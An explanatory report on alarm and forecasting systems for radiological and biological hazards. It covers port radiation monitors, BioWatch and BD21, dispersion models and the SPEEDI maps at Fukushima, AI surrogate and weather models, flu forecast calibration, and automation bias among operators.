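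Suppose a port scans 10,000 vehicles a day for radiation and 1 per cent of them carry legal goods that cause an alarm. Officers would have to scan 100 vehicles a second time each day, or 36,500 a year. If smugglers brought one radioactive source through the port that year and the monitor detected it, only 1 alarm in 36,501 would involve smuggled material. Halving the nuisance alarms would save 50 second scans a day, but more than 99.99 per cent of alarms would still come from legal goods.

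Reducing these alarms was a main aim of a US programme to replace the portal monitors at busy ports. GAO found that the new monitors were more than three years late and that those being tested had higher nuisance-alarm rates than the monitors already in use. It recommended that the Department of Homeland Security reconsider its plans with the customs agency that would use the equipment. The department agreed and later dropped the second phase of the purchase. It is still buying monitors under the first phase and trying to reduce their nuisance alarms.

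## Detecting biological agents in the air

Officers at a port can usually tell ceramic tiles from caesium with a second scan, because each isotope emits photons at fixed energies. Biological hazards have no equivalent of those fixed energies. City air is full of living and once-living material, and a detector has to find a dangerous organism among harmless ones that can look almost the same. BioWatch has sampled the air of American cities for dangerous organisms since 2003, and in 2019 the US government began a programme to replace it with a system based on machine learning.

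### Particles, relatives and missing examples

Fluorescence sensors shine ultraviolet light on each airborne particle and count it as biological if it glows within a certain band of wavelengths. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) explains that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can glow in the same band as a dangerous organism. The sensor therefore also responds to much of what is normally in the air.

Genetic tests are far more specific, but each one finds only the DNA sequences its designers chose. A harmless relative of a pathogen can carry the same sequences and produce a positive result. Organisms also evolve, unlike the molecules of a chemical weapon. Because some pathogens occur naturally, even a correct identification doesn't prove that anyone released them.

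Developers also have almost no examples of an attack. They cannot release anthrax in a city to test their sensors, whereas a radiation laboratory can test a detector with real caesium. The 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, which infected 22 people and killed five, was carried out through letters, so it provides little evidence of what a street sensor would record during a release into the air.

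### From air filter to laboratory result

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) installed the first BioWatch collectors within 80 days after the president announced the programme. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) describes a network of about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas, most of them outdoors. Each collector draws air through a filter, which staff usually take to a public health laboratory once a day.

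The laboratory washes the particles off the filter, extracts their DNA and applies the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen sequences until there is enough DNA to detect. It first runs one test for each of five biological agents. If a test is positive, the laboratory runs several more for other sequences from the same agent. If those are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch actionable result". A local committee of health officials and emergency responders then decides with DHS whether the public is at risk.

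Results arrive 12 to 36 hours after the collector captures an agent. The filter can stay in the collector for up to 24 of those hours, retrieval and transport take up to 4, and laboratory analysis takes up to 8. Faster analysis alone could therefore cut at most 8 hours from the longest delay of 36.

### The 149 alarms

Laboratories declared 149 actionable results from 2003 to 2014, and none involved an attack or a threat to public health. If 600 collectors each supplied one filter a day, the rate was about one actionable result for every 18,000 filters. Attacks are so much rarer that all 149 were false alarms, even at this low rate.

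A single false alarm can occupy many people. On 28 August 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times, BioWatch gave a false warning of tularaemia, a bacterial disease, at the Democratic convention in Denver, where Barack Obama was due to speak. The White House, DHS and Colorado health officials discussed it for six hours before the state concluded there had been no attack. Chris Lindley, who led the state's emergency response, recalled hundreds of people debating quarantine and antibiotics.

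GAO attributes most of the 149 alarms to a harmless relative of the tularaemia bacterium that occurs naturally in the environment. Scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were before BioWatch, and the additional tests did not screen them out. In a simplified example, the pathogen carries sequences A, B, C and D, and its relative carries only A, B and C. A laboratory that screens for A and confirms with B and C will get three positive results from either organism. Repeating the tests will not help, because only a test for D can distinguish the two.

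BioWatch introduced such a test in December 2012. It had already changed its initial screening tests and, in August 2011, adopted a stricter limit on the number of copying cycles. Each cycle can at most double the DNA, so

N = N₀ × 2ⁿ

where N₀ is the number of copies at the start and N the number after n cycles. Thirty cycles can turn one copy into about a billion. PCR sometimes copies DNA that does not belong to the target, and allowing more cycles gives these errors more chance to produce a positive result. But a sample with little target DNA also needs many cycles. If a laboratory lowers its limit by three cycles, a sample must start with eight times as much target DNA to count as positive. As with the alarm threshold of a radiation detector, fewer false alarms come at the cost of more misses.

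There were no alarms between the last of these changes and the end of 2014. GAO says this is consistent with an improvement, but notes that the number of alarms per year had varied widely before, for unknown reasons. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect no permanent solution because new strains and new related organisms keep appearing.

### What BioWatch can detect

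BioWatch's past alarms help show how often it raises an alarm when there has been no attack, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would detect a real one. GAO found in 2015 that DHS had no reliable information on this. DHS officials maintained that the system could detect a catastrophic attack, which they defined as one that makes at least 10,000 people ill. In 12 years, however, DHS had never worked out what this goal required of a single collector and its laboratory, such as the lowest concentration they had to detect, so it could not tell whether a test result was good enough.

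The tests were also limited. Only one of the four main tests covered the whole process, from collector to laboratory result. That test was done in a chamber with killed versions of four of the five agents, and it left out the substances in city air that can interfere with detection.

DHS relied on computer simulations to connect such results to a real attack, but none of the simulations were built for that purpose. One group modelled hypothetical networks with every collector in the best possible place. Another, which DHS used to choose sites for its collectors, used a sensitivity figure from a 2004 test with a single agent, and the equipment had changed since then.

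The site studies also used a measure that gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. DHS preferred it because BioWatch exists to protect public health, but it does not show whether the system meets the stated goal. For example, if a simulation contains two attacks, one that infects 100,000 people and one that infects 12,000, and the network detects only the larger, it scores 89 per cent despite missing half of the attacks that DHS would call catastrophic.

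GAO advised DHS not to upgrade BioWatch until the department knew what the existing system could do. DHS agreed but had still not carried out the recommendation in 2021, when it was two years into a programme to replace BioWatch.

### BD21's anomaly detector

DHS had already tried twice to shorten the delay. The first attempt was an automatic laboratory in a box that would test the air every four to six hours. Officials based its required sensitivity on what they thought the technology could achieve, without working out what level would protect the public, and the equipment fell far short of the requirement. DHS cancelled the project in 2014 after an analysis failed to show that the benefits justified the cost. It then considered adding particle sensors to the existing collectors, but dropped the idea in 2018 because of the cost and frequent false alarms.

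The next programme, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), kept the particle sensors but changed how the system would interpret their signals. Commercial sensors have built-in rules for deciding when to raise an alarm. BD21 would bypass these rules and send the signals and weather data to an algorithm that had learned what normal air looks like at each location. If the algorithm found an anomaly, it would notify the authorities and start a collector. Responders would then test the sample on the spot with a portable device, and a laboratory would confirm the result with PCR. DHS hoped to cut the total time to between four and nine hours, mostly by no longer waiting for the daily filter.

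Learning the background could reduce false alarms, as an invented example shows. A sensor normally counts 200 glowing particles a minute, with a standard deviation of 20, and a built-in rule raises an alarm above 260. On spring mornings, pollen raises the average to 300 and the standard deviation to 30, so about nine readings in ten set off a false alarm. Like the distance test for unfamiliar samples, an anomaly detector measures how many standard deviations a reading lies from the average, here the average for that place, season and weather. A count of 320 on a spring morning is only 0.7 standard deviations above that average, too few to justify an alarm. BD21's algorithm would combine readings from several sensors and could learn more complicated patterns, but the principle is similar.

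An anomaly alarm gives less information than a BioWatch result because it shows only that the air is unusual. DHS wanted BD21 to detect new threats as well as known ones, and an anomaly detector might pick up a new one. But GAO pointed out that PCR could not then identify an organism for which no test existed. The laboratory would need other methods, which could take up the hours saved in detection.

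### Training on simulated releases

The programme recorded outdoor air in 12 parts of the country in 2019. Its developers then added the simulated signal of a release to some of the recordings, so that each of these examples had the form

x = b + r

where b is real background and r is the simulated release. One version of the data had labels showing which examples contained a release, and another had no labels. The developers used part of each for training and the rest for testing.

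This is a sensible way to make up for the lack of real attacks, and the RADAI city simulations do much the same for radiation. But the simulated releases appear in both BD21's training data and its test data, so the test cannot show whether the system performs worse in the field than in simulation. The programme planned to check this separately in a test chamber.

The sensors that recorded the real half of the data were known for false alarms, and somebody had to remove faulty stretches, such as those recorded during maintenance. Staff at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on the project, preferred to have experts do this rather than an automatic process. Each recording also included a time and a location, so that background from one area would not be used in an algorithm meant for another. A plan by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory required the data to reflect seasonal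 changes in pollen, temperature and humidity, and every relevant source of interference, such as diesel fumes. A new city would therefore probably need its own recordings, made over many months.

In November 2020 the programme decided to start with indoor sites, where it saw a better chance of success. Indoor particles can differ considerably from outdoor ones, so the recordings from the 12 outdoor areas were of limited use for the planned first version. DHS began recording indoors the same month, at two places in and around New York.

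GAO found that nobody had developed or used such an algorithm to detect biological agents in a civilian city. The Department of Defense was working on one for military units, and officials from both the department and BD21 thought it could take years. BD21's officials planned to run the sensors' built-in rules and the new algorithm in the same place and compare their false alarms. GAO considered this comparison necessary, but it would be fair only if both methods had the same detection rate.

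### The case for BD21 and the objections

BD21's officials proposed that staff at first continue to collect filters every day, as they did for BioWatch, and compare the laboratory results with the algorithm's alarms. The algorithm would determine when to take a sample only after local authorities had gained confidence in it. This arrangement would keep the existing protection in place and give a realistic measure of the false-alarm rate. However, it could hardly measure the detection rate, even over several years, because without an attack almost every filter would be negative.

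Keeping BioWatch unchanged was an unattractive alternative. Tom Ridge, who had overseen its installation as the first head of DHS, said in November 2018 that "none of us really believe" in it. James McDonnell, the DHS official in charge of BD21, told the Los Angeles Times in early 2019 that the new system would be faster and more reliable, and that better computing might help it distinguish harmless material from dangerous material. He said he restrained the programme's scientists with the advice "Don't let perfection be the enemy of good enough", and he hoped to install as many as 9,000 devices by 2025.

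Some of those scientists had tested the sensors. A report by the Johns Hopkins laboratory, which the newspaper obtained, found that the sensors often could not distinguish pathogens from pollen or paper dust and had missed many of the test particles in trials at an army laboratory. Stephen Morse, a microbiologist who had spent 32 years at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did not think the technology was ready to replace BioWatch. Most of the work on the algorithm came after these criticisms. It might have reduced false alarms but could not have fixed the misses, because software cannot recover a signal that the sensor never recorded.

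The armed forces had used similar sensors for years and tolerated the errors. Soldiers can put on masks when an alarm sounds and take them off when it proves false. Stephen Reeves, a retired general whose staff had developed BioWatch's sampling method, thought this would not work in a city: "You can't deal with that with the public."

The Institute for Defense Analyses reached a more favourable conclusion in an analysis commissioned by DHS, finding that every version of BD21 it considered would be worth the money. It also found that an outdoor system would have to sample continuously to match BioWatch's chance of detecting an attack, and warned that the likely number of false alarms could make sampling on demand unacceptable to local authorities. All its results assumed that developers would finish an algorithm that then existed only as a limited prototype.

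The local authorities that would have had to operate BD21 raised their own objections at workshops in 2019. Health officials and emergency responders did not know whether the command centre would be federal or local, who would assess an anomaly first, or in what form they would receive the information. They also worried that the portable tests were complicated and that the results would depend on the tester's skill. The Johns Hopkins researchers had recommended leaving these tests out. Dust can contaminate a sample prepared in the field, and a laboratory would have to confirm the result anyway before officials took any drastic step.

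The time portable tests would save depends on what officials are willing to do without a laboratory result. DHS had modest measures in mind, such as redirecting a building's ventilation or keeping people out. McDonnell would "probably" have sought to close New York's Pennsylvania Station if a sensor and a portable test were both positive, but not to hand out medicines. The Johns Hopkins report predicted that civilian officials would wait for the laboratory before ordering an evacuation, in which case the portable test would have saved little time.

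### BioWatch and BD21 in 2026

BioWatch appears to have lasted longer than the plans to replace it. In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, published in November 2026, the commentator Al Mauroni discusses a *New York Times* article on the 25 years since the anthrax letters. Mauroni (2026) summarises the article as a complaint that the government has not done enough to modernise and expand BioWatch, and dismisses its headline, which called the country still vulnerable, as clickbait.

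It is less clear what became of BD21. In 2021 it was in DHS's most expensive class of purchases, those costing at least $1 billion over their lifetime. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), published in June, reviews 27 of the department's 36 major programmes, and the 27 include neither BD21 nor BioWatch. The review left out nine programmes for various reasons, so BD21's absence does not prove that DHS cancelled it. But the review also gives no sign that BD21 ever reached the cities.

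DHS's recent requests to industry suggest that it is still looking for an anomaly-detection algorithm. *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department asked companies in May how AI could improve biological monitoring and anomaly detection, seven years after work on the same question began under BD21. This work is now one of the three main priorities of the department's science directorate. The directorate is testing about 16 detection technologies in boxes around the New York subway and may add test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. David Alexander, its senior science adviser, does not expect any one technology to solve the problem.

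In September the directorate also opened a competition worth nearly $1 million for algorithms that detect biological threats. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) reports that eight entrants reached the second stage in November and that each received an award of up to $10,000. Their algorithms will look for known, new and unknown threats in metagenomic data, which come from sequencing all the genetic material in a sample.

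Such data contain much more information than a count of fluorescent particles, and unlike PCR, they do not restrict the search to sequences chosen in advance. But an ordinary air sample contains DNA from many harmless organisms that are missing from reference libraries, so an unfamiliar sequence is not by itself a reason for alarm. US officials told GAO in 2017 that metagenomic data were hard to interpret. Real attacks will be as scarce in the training data as they were for BD21. Sequencing also needs a sample, so a better algorithm will not by itself shorten the hours a filter spends in the collector.

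## Predicting spread from uncertain inputs

A detector measures only the air around it. To decide which streets to evacuate, responders also need a forecast of where the released material will go, usually from a dispersion model. Even a sound model can give a badly wrong forecast, because the wind is uncertain and the source term (what was released and how) is often unknown.

### From a release to a map

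A dispersion model moves the material with the wind and spreads it out as turbulence mixes it with clean air. The simplest common version, the Gaussian plume, assumes a steady release in a steady wind over flat ground:

C(x, y, z) = Q / (2π u σ_y σ_z) × e^(−y² / 2σ_y²) × [e^(−(z − H)² / 2σ_z²) + e^(−(z + H)² / 2σ_z²)]

C is the concentration at a point x metres downwind of the source, y metres to the side of the plume's centreline and z metres above the ground. Q is the amount released per second, u the wind speed and H the height of the release. The plume's sideways and vertical spread, σ_y and σ_z, grow with x and are larger on a sunny afternoon than on a clear night. The first exponential makes the concentration fall off in a bell curve on either side of the centreline. The two exponentials in brackets do the same for height, and the second accounts for material that reaches the ground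 and, in this model, bounces back up.

A program evaluates the formula for every cell of a grid and maps the results. Other models relax the formula's assumptions. Gaussian puff models treat the release as a series of separate clouds, each moving with the wind as it changes. Lagrangian particle models track many simulated particles through a weather forecast. Computational fluid dynamics simulates the flow around individual buildings, which can take hours.

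In the formula, C is proportional to Q, so if the true release is twice as large as assumed, every value on the map is half the true value. This error doesn't change the plume's position on the map, but an error in wind direction does.

### A wind direction ten degrees out

If the forecast wind direction is wrong by 10 degrees, the predicted centreline at 5 km from the source is about 880 m from the true one (5,000 × tan 10°). In cloudy or windy weather over open country, σ_y at that distance is about 330 m. The model's prediction for a point on the true centreline is therefore 2.9 per cent of the actual concentration (e^(−880² / (2 × 330²))).

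| Error in wind direction | Sideways shift at 5 km | Prediction on the true centreline, as a share of the actual value |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 175 m | 87% |
| 5° | 440 m | 42% |
| 10° | 880 m | 2.9% |
| 20° | 1,820 m | Practically zero |

The map would show people on the plume's true centreline as almost safe, and would show the full concentration over a neighbourhood that receives hardly any. On a clear night, when the plume's crosswind spread (σ_y) may be only half as large, even the 10-degree error would reduce the predicted concentration on the true centreline to practically zero. The same wind error is therefore more harmful when the plume is narrow, although the map looks more precise.

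### Working backwards to the source term

When nobody knows what a site has released, analysts can estimate it from sensor readings. They run the dispersion model for many possible releases and compare the readings that each would have produced with the real ones. Bayesian methods give every candidate a probability:

P(release | readings) ∝ P(readings | release) × P(release)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate explains the readings, and the second measures how plausible the candidate was before the readings. A false reading from a faulty sensor distorts the result, and having too few accurate readings can also distort it.

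The plume in the previous example shows why. A sensor 5 km downwind gives the same reading for a release centred directly over it and for one 35 times as large centred 880 m to the side. A second sensor 880 m to the left of the first would help tell the two apart if the larger plume passed on the left, because it would then read very high. If the larger plume passed on the right, the second sensor would read close to zero for both releases, and background levels could hide the difference.

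*Localisation of a source of biochemical agent dispersion using binary measurements* (2016) describes another ambiguity, which arises with sensors that report only whether the concentration is above a threshold. If this threshold is unknown, doubling both it and the release rate gives the same readings, so the method can locate the source but cannot determine its release rate.

Adding sensors reduces the ambiguity, especially if they are well placed. *Adaptive degenerate space method for source term estimation* (2020) notes that earlier methods located a source accurately in a well-known field trial, but that the trial had many detectors in an area only 200 metres square. It proposes placing each new detector where it should rule out the most remaining candidate sources.

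Neural networks can speed up the search for the source of a release, but they don't supply the missing information. *Rapid Parameter Inference with Uncertainty Quantification for a Radiological Plume Source Identification Problem* (2025) trained networks to estimate a caesium-137 release from fixed detectors' readings. The training data came from a simple plume formula because detailed simulations of a city would have taken too long. The networks were given the wind speed, but in a real emergency the wind between buildings would also be unknown.

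### SPEEDI at Fukushima

Japan had built a forecasting system, SPEEDI, for accidents like the one at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. A second system was supposed to use plant data to supply the source term, an estimate of the radioactive release, but it provided none. Operators therefore ran SPEEDI with an assumed release of one becquerel per hour, a negligible amount, and produced hourly maps from the afternoon of 11 March. These maps could show where a plume would go, but estimating its danger required the actual amount released, because concentration is proportional to that amount.

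Chino's *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* later compared the maps with data from monitoring posts. On 12 March, officials requested a forecast before operators vented gas from the first reactor, and received it by 13:42. It showed the plume heading towards Kamihatori, 5.6 km north-west of the plant, where the dose rate reached 1,590 microsieverts per hour at 15:00. Another forecast, at 06:51 on 15 March, predicted the contamination that settled to the north-west that evening.

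The hourly maps often ran one to three hours behind the real plume when the wind was changing direction. They failed in nearly calm air on the mornings of 12 and 13 March, when small amounts of radiation spread in several directions. Forecasts of the total over many hours matched the measurements better because timing errors partly cancelled out. Chino's employer, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, grew out of the institute that developed SPEEDI, so the favourable verdict is not independent. However, the comparison uses the prefecture's measurements.

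SPEEDI's forecasts reached the nuclear safety agency but not the prime minister or the local authorities, who needed them. Bellona (2011), an environmental organisation, relayed an Associated Press report that SPEEDI had placed Karino Elementary School, 10 km from the plant, directly in the path of a plume. Officials turned the school into an evacuation shelter.

Official inquiries disagreed about whether the forecasts should have guided the evacuation. The government's investigation committee and an independent commission thought they should have, while parliament's commission considered them of limited use and wanted better monitoring instead. But systematic monitoring began only on 15 March, after the first venting and explosions. In the first days, an incomplete forecast was the only timely indication of where the plume would go, and it would have been enough to rule out a shelter in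 the predicted path.

A measurement can supply the missing release rate. If the map for a release of one becquerel per hour predicts a certain dose rate at a monitoring post and the measured dose rate is a trillion times higher, the release was about a trillion becquerels per hour. This works only if the map puts the plume in the right place at the right time. From 17 March, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission used monitoring data to estimate the release, and on 23 March it used the result to choose areas where children needed thyroid checks. According to Sugiyama, Nasstrom and colleagues (2012), US responders calculated possible doses from hypothetical releases and also used measurements to estimate the source and refine their models.

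### Faster substitutes for dispersion models

Source-term estimation may require thousands of dispersion model runs, and planning for all kinds of weather requires even more. A neural network trained on the model's output can replace these slow runs. *Deep Learning Surrogates for Real-Time Gas Emission Inversion* (2025) runs a detailed flow simulation in advance for many hypothetical sources and trains a network to predict the resulting sensor readings.

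Murat, Gabrielli and Sanchez Espinoza (2026), in *A Deep Learning Surrogate Model for Rapid Prediction of Atmospheric Radioisotope Dispersion*, built a neural network to substitute for JRODOS, a European system for nuclear emergencies. The network uses wind, temperature and pressure at 25 points around a fictitious plant in Germany to predict the dose rate in 8,056 map cells. A run takes 0.08 seconds, compared with 135 for JRODOS. In most test cases the network put the plume in the right place and predicted dose rates similar to those from JRODOS, though it tended to overestimate the peaks because the researchers had penalised underestimates in training.

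However, the network fails when the plume stays close to the plant and produces very high local doses. These cases are among the most dangerous, and they probably occur in light wind, when SPEEDI also failed. The network was also trained on only one site and one source term, with a fixed mixture of radionuclides leaving a 150-metre stack in half an hour. The test may also be too easy, because the 1,000 simulations, each 24 hours long, started at random times in a single year. Many therefore overlapped, and the tenth of the data used for testing probably shared much of its weather with the training data.

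A network can also be unreliable for conditions that fall between those in its training data. *Interpolation-Driven Machine Learning Approaches for Plume Shine Dose Estimation* (2026) estimates the gamma radiation dose that people receive from a passing radioactive cloud. Models trained on a sparse table of distances, release heights and weather categories gave unstable predictions, so the paper used interpolation to fill the gaps in the table before training.

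*From Regional to Global* (2026) tested GATES, a neural network substitute for the UK Met Office's particle model, on other continents. GATES runs about 1,000 times faster than the full model. For each measurement, it maps the upwind places whose emissions could have contributed. The purpose was to track greenhouse gases, but source-term estimation needs the same kind of map. The table shows how well the GATES maps overlapped with those of the full model, calculated as the area that both maps mark divided by the area that at least one marks.

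| Training regions | South America | East Asia | South Asia | North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South America only | 57% | 27% | 35% | 52% |
| East Asia only | 57% | 58% | 61% | 69% |
| All four | 57% | 59% | 62% | 69% |
| All except the test region | 55% | 55% | 61% | 68% |

A network trained only on South America did badly in East Asia. A network trained on a similar number of examples from the three regions outside East Asia did almost as well there as one trained on East Asia itself, so varied training data can prepare a model for an unfamiliar place. When the training data come from a single region, the choice of region also matters, since networks trained only on South Asia or North Africa scored 53 and 52 per cent in East Asia.

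The overlap score does not capture some errors. In South America, the East Asian network matched the local one on overlap, but its mean squared error was almost six times as large because it marked about the right area with the wrong values. All the networks had high errors in mountains, where the wind is more complicated.

Substitute models can also imitate simulations of individual cities. insideHPC's *LLNL deep learning model predicts toxic plume movement* (2025) reports that ST-GasNet, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, predicts a toxic plume's movement in a few minutes, while existing models can take hours. Its developers tested it on simulated plumes. It needs maps of the plume's early behaviour as input, and in an emergency these would have to come from scattered sensors or another model.

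Some neural networks make forecasts without a source term. *Atmospheric Diffusion-Guided Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Nuclear Radiation Forecasting* (2026) describes one that takes live readings from 3,627 radiation stations and forecasts radiation at all of them within seconds. The paper recommends using the network to find stations likely to exceed a limit, then using a dispersion model to trace the source and calculate doses. This division is sensible because an archive of routine readings contains few or no large accidents from which a network could learn how such a plume behaves.

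Leaving out emissions can also make a real plume disappear from the forecast. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) examined Aurora, an AI model of the atmosphere, during wildfires in north-western Spain in July 2022. Aurora's inputs included the initial smoke but no information about continuing emissions. Within 24 hours, its forecast had blurred the plume's carbon monoxide into the surrounding air, while the European CAMS forecast still showed a distinct plume moving north. Aurora had smoothed away local peaks, which often matter most for people's exposure.

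### AI weather forecasts as input

Even a perfect copy of a dispersion model depends on the weather forecast it receives. In *Sensitivity of WRF Operational Forecasting to AIFS Initialisation*, Arasa Agudo, García-Valdecasas Ojeda and colleagues (2025) compared three global forecasts over a month around Huelva, an industrial city in southern Spain. AIFS is the AI system of the European weather centre ECMWF, IFS is ECMWF's physical model, and GFS is the American physical model. The researchers used each forecast to drive a regional weather model with a 1 km grid, then fed its winds into a dispersion model.

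The GFS, IFS and AIFS forecasts had almost the same average errors in wind speed and direction. They also produced broadly similar plumes for a hypothetical release on 24 April 2025. On 27 April, the simulated plume moved towards the city with GFS, but west and west-north-west with IFS and AIFS. The researchers also traced a real episode of sulphur dioxide pollution backwards that day. The GFS trace led to the industrial area south of the city, while the IFS and AIFS traces led to an area with no major source, which suggests that GFS was right.

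ECMWF's physical model made the same error, so it would be wrong to blame AI for it. AIFS was trained partly on that model's forecasts, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation. The public GFS data also had 41 vertical levels, compared with 13 in the European data, and the study covered only two episodes. It still shows that a model that is accurate on average over a month can predict the wrong plume on a particular afternoon. The local weather stations recorded wind direction only to the nearest 45 degrees, which is too coarse to verify a forecast to within 10 degrees.

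AI can also add local detail to a coarse forecast. In *Dispersion Simulation Using the 1-km Gridded Wind Fields*, Sekiyama and Kajino (2025) trained neural networks to convert winds from a 5 km grid to a 1 km grid for the mountainous area around Tokyo. The method is about 1,000 times faster than a physical model. They simulated a continuous release in Tokyo throughout 2018 and treated a full 1 km simulation as the truth.

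The AI winds gave better results than the 5 km winds in every month. For example, they bent plumes around Mount Fuji, where the coarse model sent one straight across because its terrain was too gentle. But their results were closer to those of the 5 km winds than to those of real 1 km winds, and were especially poor in August and September, probably because of typhoons. For long periods on two days in October, predictions using the 5 km winds covered only 10 to 30 per cent of the area that was actually above the chosen concentration. Over the same periods, they correctly showed close to 100 per cent of the clean area as clean, because most of the map was clean.

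Both the substitute models and the sharpened wind fields were tested mainly against other models. A network that perfectly matches the model it was trained to imitate also reproduces that model's errors, which can be detected only with measurements from real releases or harmless tracer gases.

### Ensembles and prediction intervals

Forecasters can show some of the uncertainty by running a model many times with slightly different inputs to produce an ensemble. ECMWF provides an ensemble of 50 weather forecasts. Carion (2025) combined the ensembles issued at five different times to obtain 250 forecasts, and ran each through two dispersion models. If 50 of the 250 plumes exceed a safety limit at a school, the estimated chance of exceeding the limit there is 20 per cent. At 135 seconds a run, 250 runs in sequence would take more than nine hours, while a substitute as fast as the one for JRODOS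 would complete them in 20 seconds.

The 20 per cent figure is only as reliable as the range of inputs used. If all 250 runs assume the same release, and that release is ten times too small, the plumes will differ in direction but will all be too weak. An ensemble therefore has to vary the assumed release as well as the weather.

Forecasters often summarise an ensemble as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability. To check it, they calculate

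coverage = intervals that contained the actual value / all intervals

A model's 90 per cent intervals should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, a proportion called coverage. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, calls a model overconfident if its coverage is lower than this and underconfident if it is higher. Checking coverage is equivalent to checking the confidence calibration of a classifier.

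A forecaster can always raise coverage by making the intervals wider, so evaluations also use a score that penalises width. For a 90 per cent interval from l to u and an actual value outside it by a distance d, the score is

(u − l) + 20d

and lower is better. If 1,250 patients arrive, an interval of 800 to 1,200 scores 400 + 20 × 50 = 1,400, while one of 600 to 1,400 scores only 800. Had 1,000 arrived, the narrower interval would have won by 400 to 800. The weighted interval score combines such scores for several intervals with the error of the central forecast.

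Checking coverage takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Major releases are too rare to provide them, but influenza provides new ones every week.

### Outbreak forecasts from incomplete counts

An outbreak model predicts how many people will fall ill or need a hospital bed, and its main input is the number of recent cases. The newest counts are usually too low because some reports have not arrived. Suppose a health agency has received 600 reports for last week and normally has 60 per cent of a week's reports by this point. Dividing 600 by 0.6 gives an estimated final count of 1,000. If hospitals have started reporting faster and 75 per cent of the reports have already arrived, the true figure is 800, and the model will start from a case count that is 25 per cent too high.

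Uncorrected delays cause the opposite error. If there are 1,000 cases every week but only 600 have been reported for the latest week, the outbreak appears to be shrinking. Changes in testing can also create a false trend. If a city tests twice as many people and the share of positive results stays at 10 per cent, confirmed cases double even if infections have not increased.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, tried to avoid the delay in official figures by estimating flu from people's internet searches. It underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and at the peak of the 2012–13 season its estimate was about double the official one. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the delayed official figures would have been more accurate. News coverage can prompt healthy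 people to search for flu, and Google had changed its search engine in ways that affected what people typed, so the link between searches and illness had shifted since training. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Current forecasts use hospital data and include estimates of their uncertainty. Each week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects forecasts from about 30 teams, covering flu admissions for the current week and the next three. It combines them by taking the median, which limits the influence of any one bad model. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) checked three seasons of the combined forecasts.

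| Season | Coverage of national 50% intervals | Coverage of national 95% intervals | Coverage of state and territory 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57.7% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 44.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 70.2% | 91.7% | 91.4% |

In 2022–23, when flu arrived unusually early, nearly one in five national counts fell outside the 95 per cent interval, which should have missed only one in twenty. In 2024–25, the national 50 per cent intervals were too wide and the 95 per cent intervals were still too narrow, so the forecasts overstated the uncertainty for ordinary weeks and understated it for extreme ones. The national figures rest on only a few dozen forecasts a season, and these are not independent, because one unexpected change can make up to four forecasts of the same week inaccurate.

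Frutos and colleagues also tested ensembles that gave more weight to teams with good recent results. At least one of these beat the plain median in every season, though not always the same one. Weighting by results from the previous six weeks improved the national median in the first two seasons and made it worse in the third. A weighted average based on four weeks scored about 3.5 times worse than the plain median in 2022–23 but beat it in 2024–25. An agency could not have known in advance which ensemble would do best, and the researchers suggest that the plain median may remain the safer option.

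The study calculated the weights from the data available when the teams made their forecasts, and scored the results against counts as they stood in July 2025. A model tested on past seasons with corrected counts as its input has information that no forecaster had at the time, so it will look more accurate than it would have been. Hospitals no longer had to report after 1 May 2024, so the researchers did not score forecasts for later dates.

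*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, a generative AI model entered in the same contest, which completes a partly observed flu season much as an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture. In its first live season, 2022–23, its 50 per cent intervals contained the actual value only 36 per cent of the time, and it ranked ninth of 17 models. After changes to its training data and method, it came first of 36 in 2024–25 on the weighted interval score. It came only eleventh when judged relative to a simple baseline, a ranking more relevant to a small state. The two rankings probably differ because the unadjusted score depends mostly on places and weeks with many patients.

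Good average coverage can also hide a failure at the start of an outbreak. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that 90 per cent intervals for several diseases often had close to 90 per cent coverage up to 14 days ahead. Coverage for influenza was usually higher, but it dropped in mid-November, when admissions began to rise earlier than expected and hospitals most needed the warning.

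## Operators and language models acting on an alarm

An alarm or a forecast helps only if the person who receives it responds correctly. If a detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of real hazards and the operator acts on 70 per cent of those alarms, only 63 per cent of the hazards get a response (0.9 × 0.7). The operator can also act on a wrong output. Developers now propose using language models to summarise events and suggest actions to the operator, but these models also make errors.

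### Accepting a wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it from aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

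| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. Real tools have different error rates, and rarer errors might be harder to catch.

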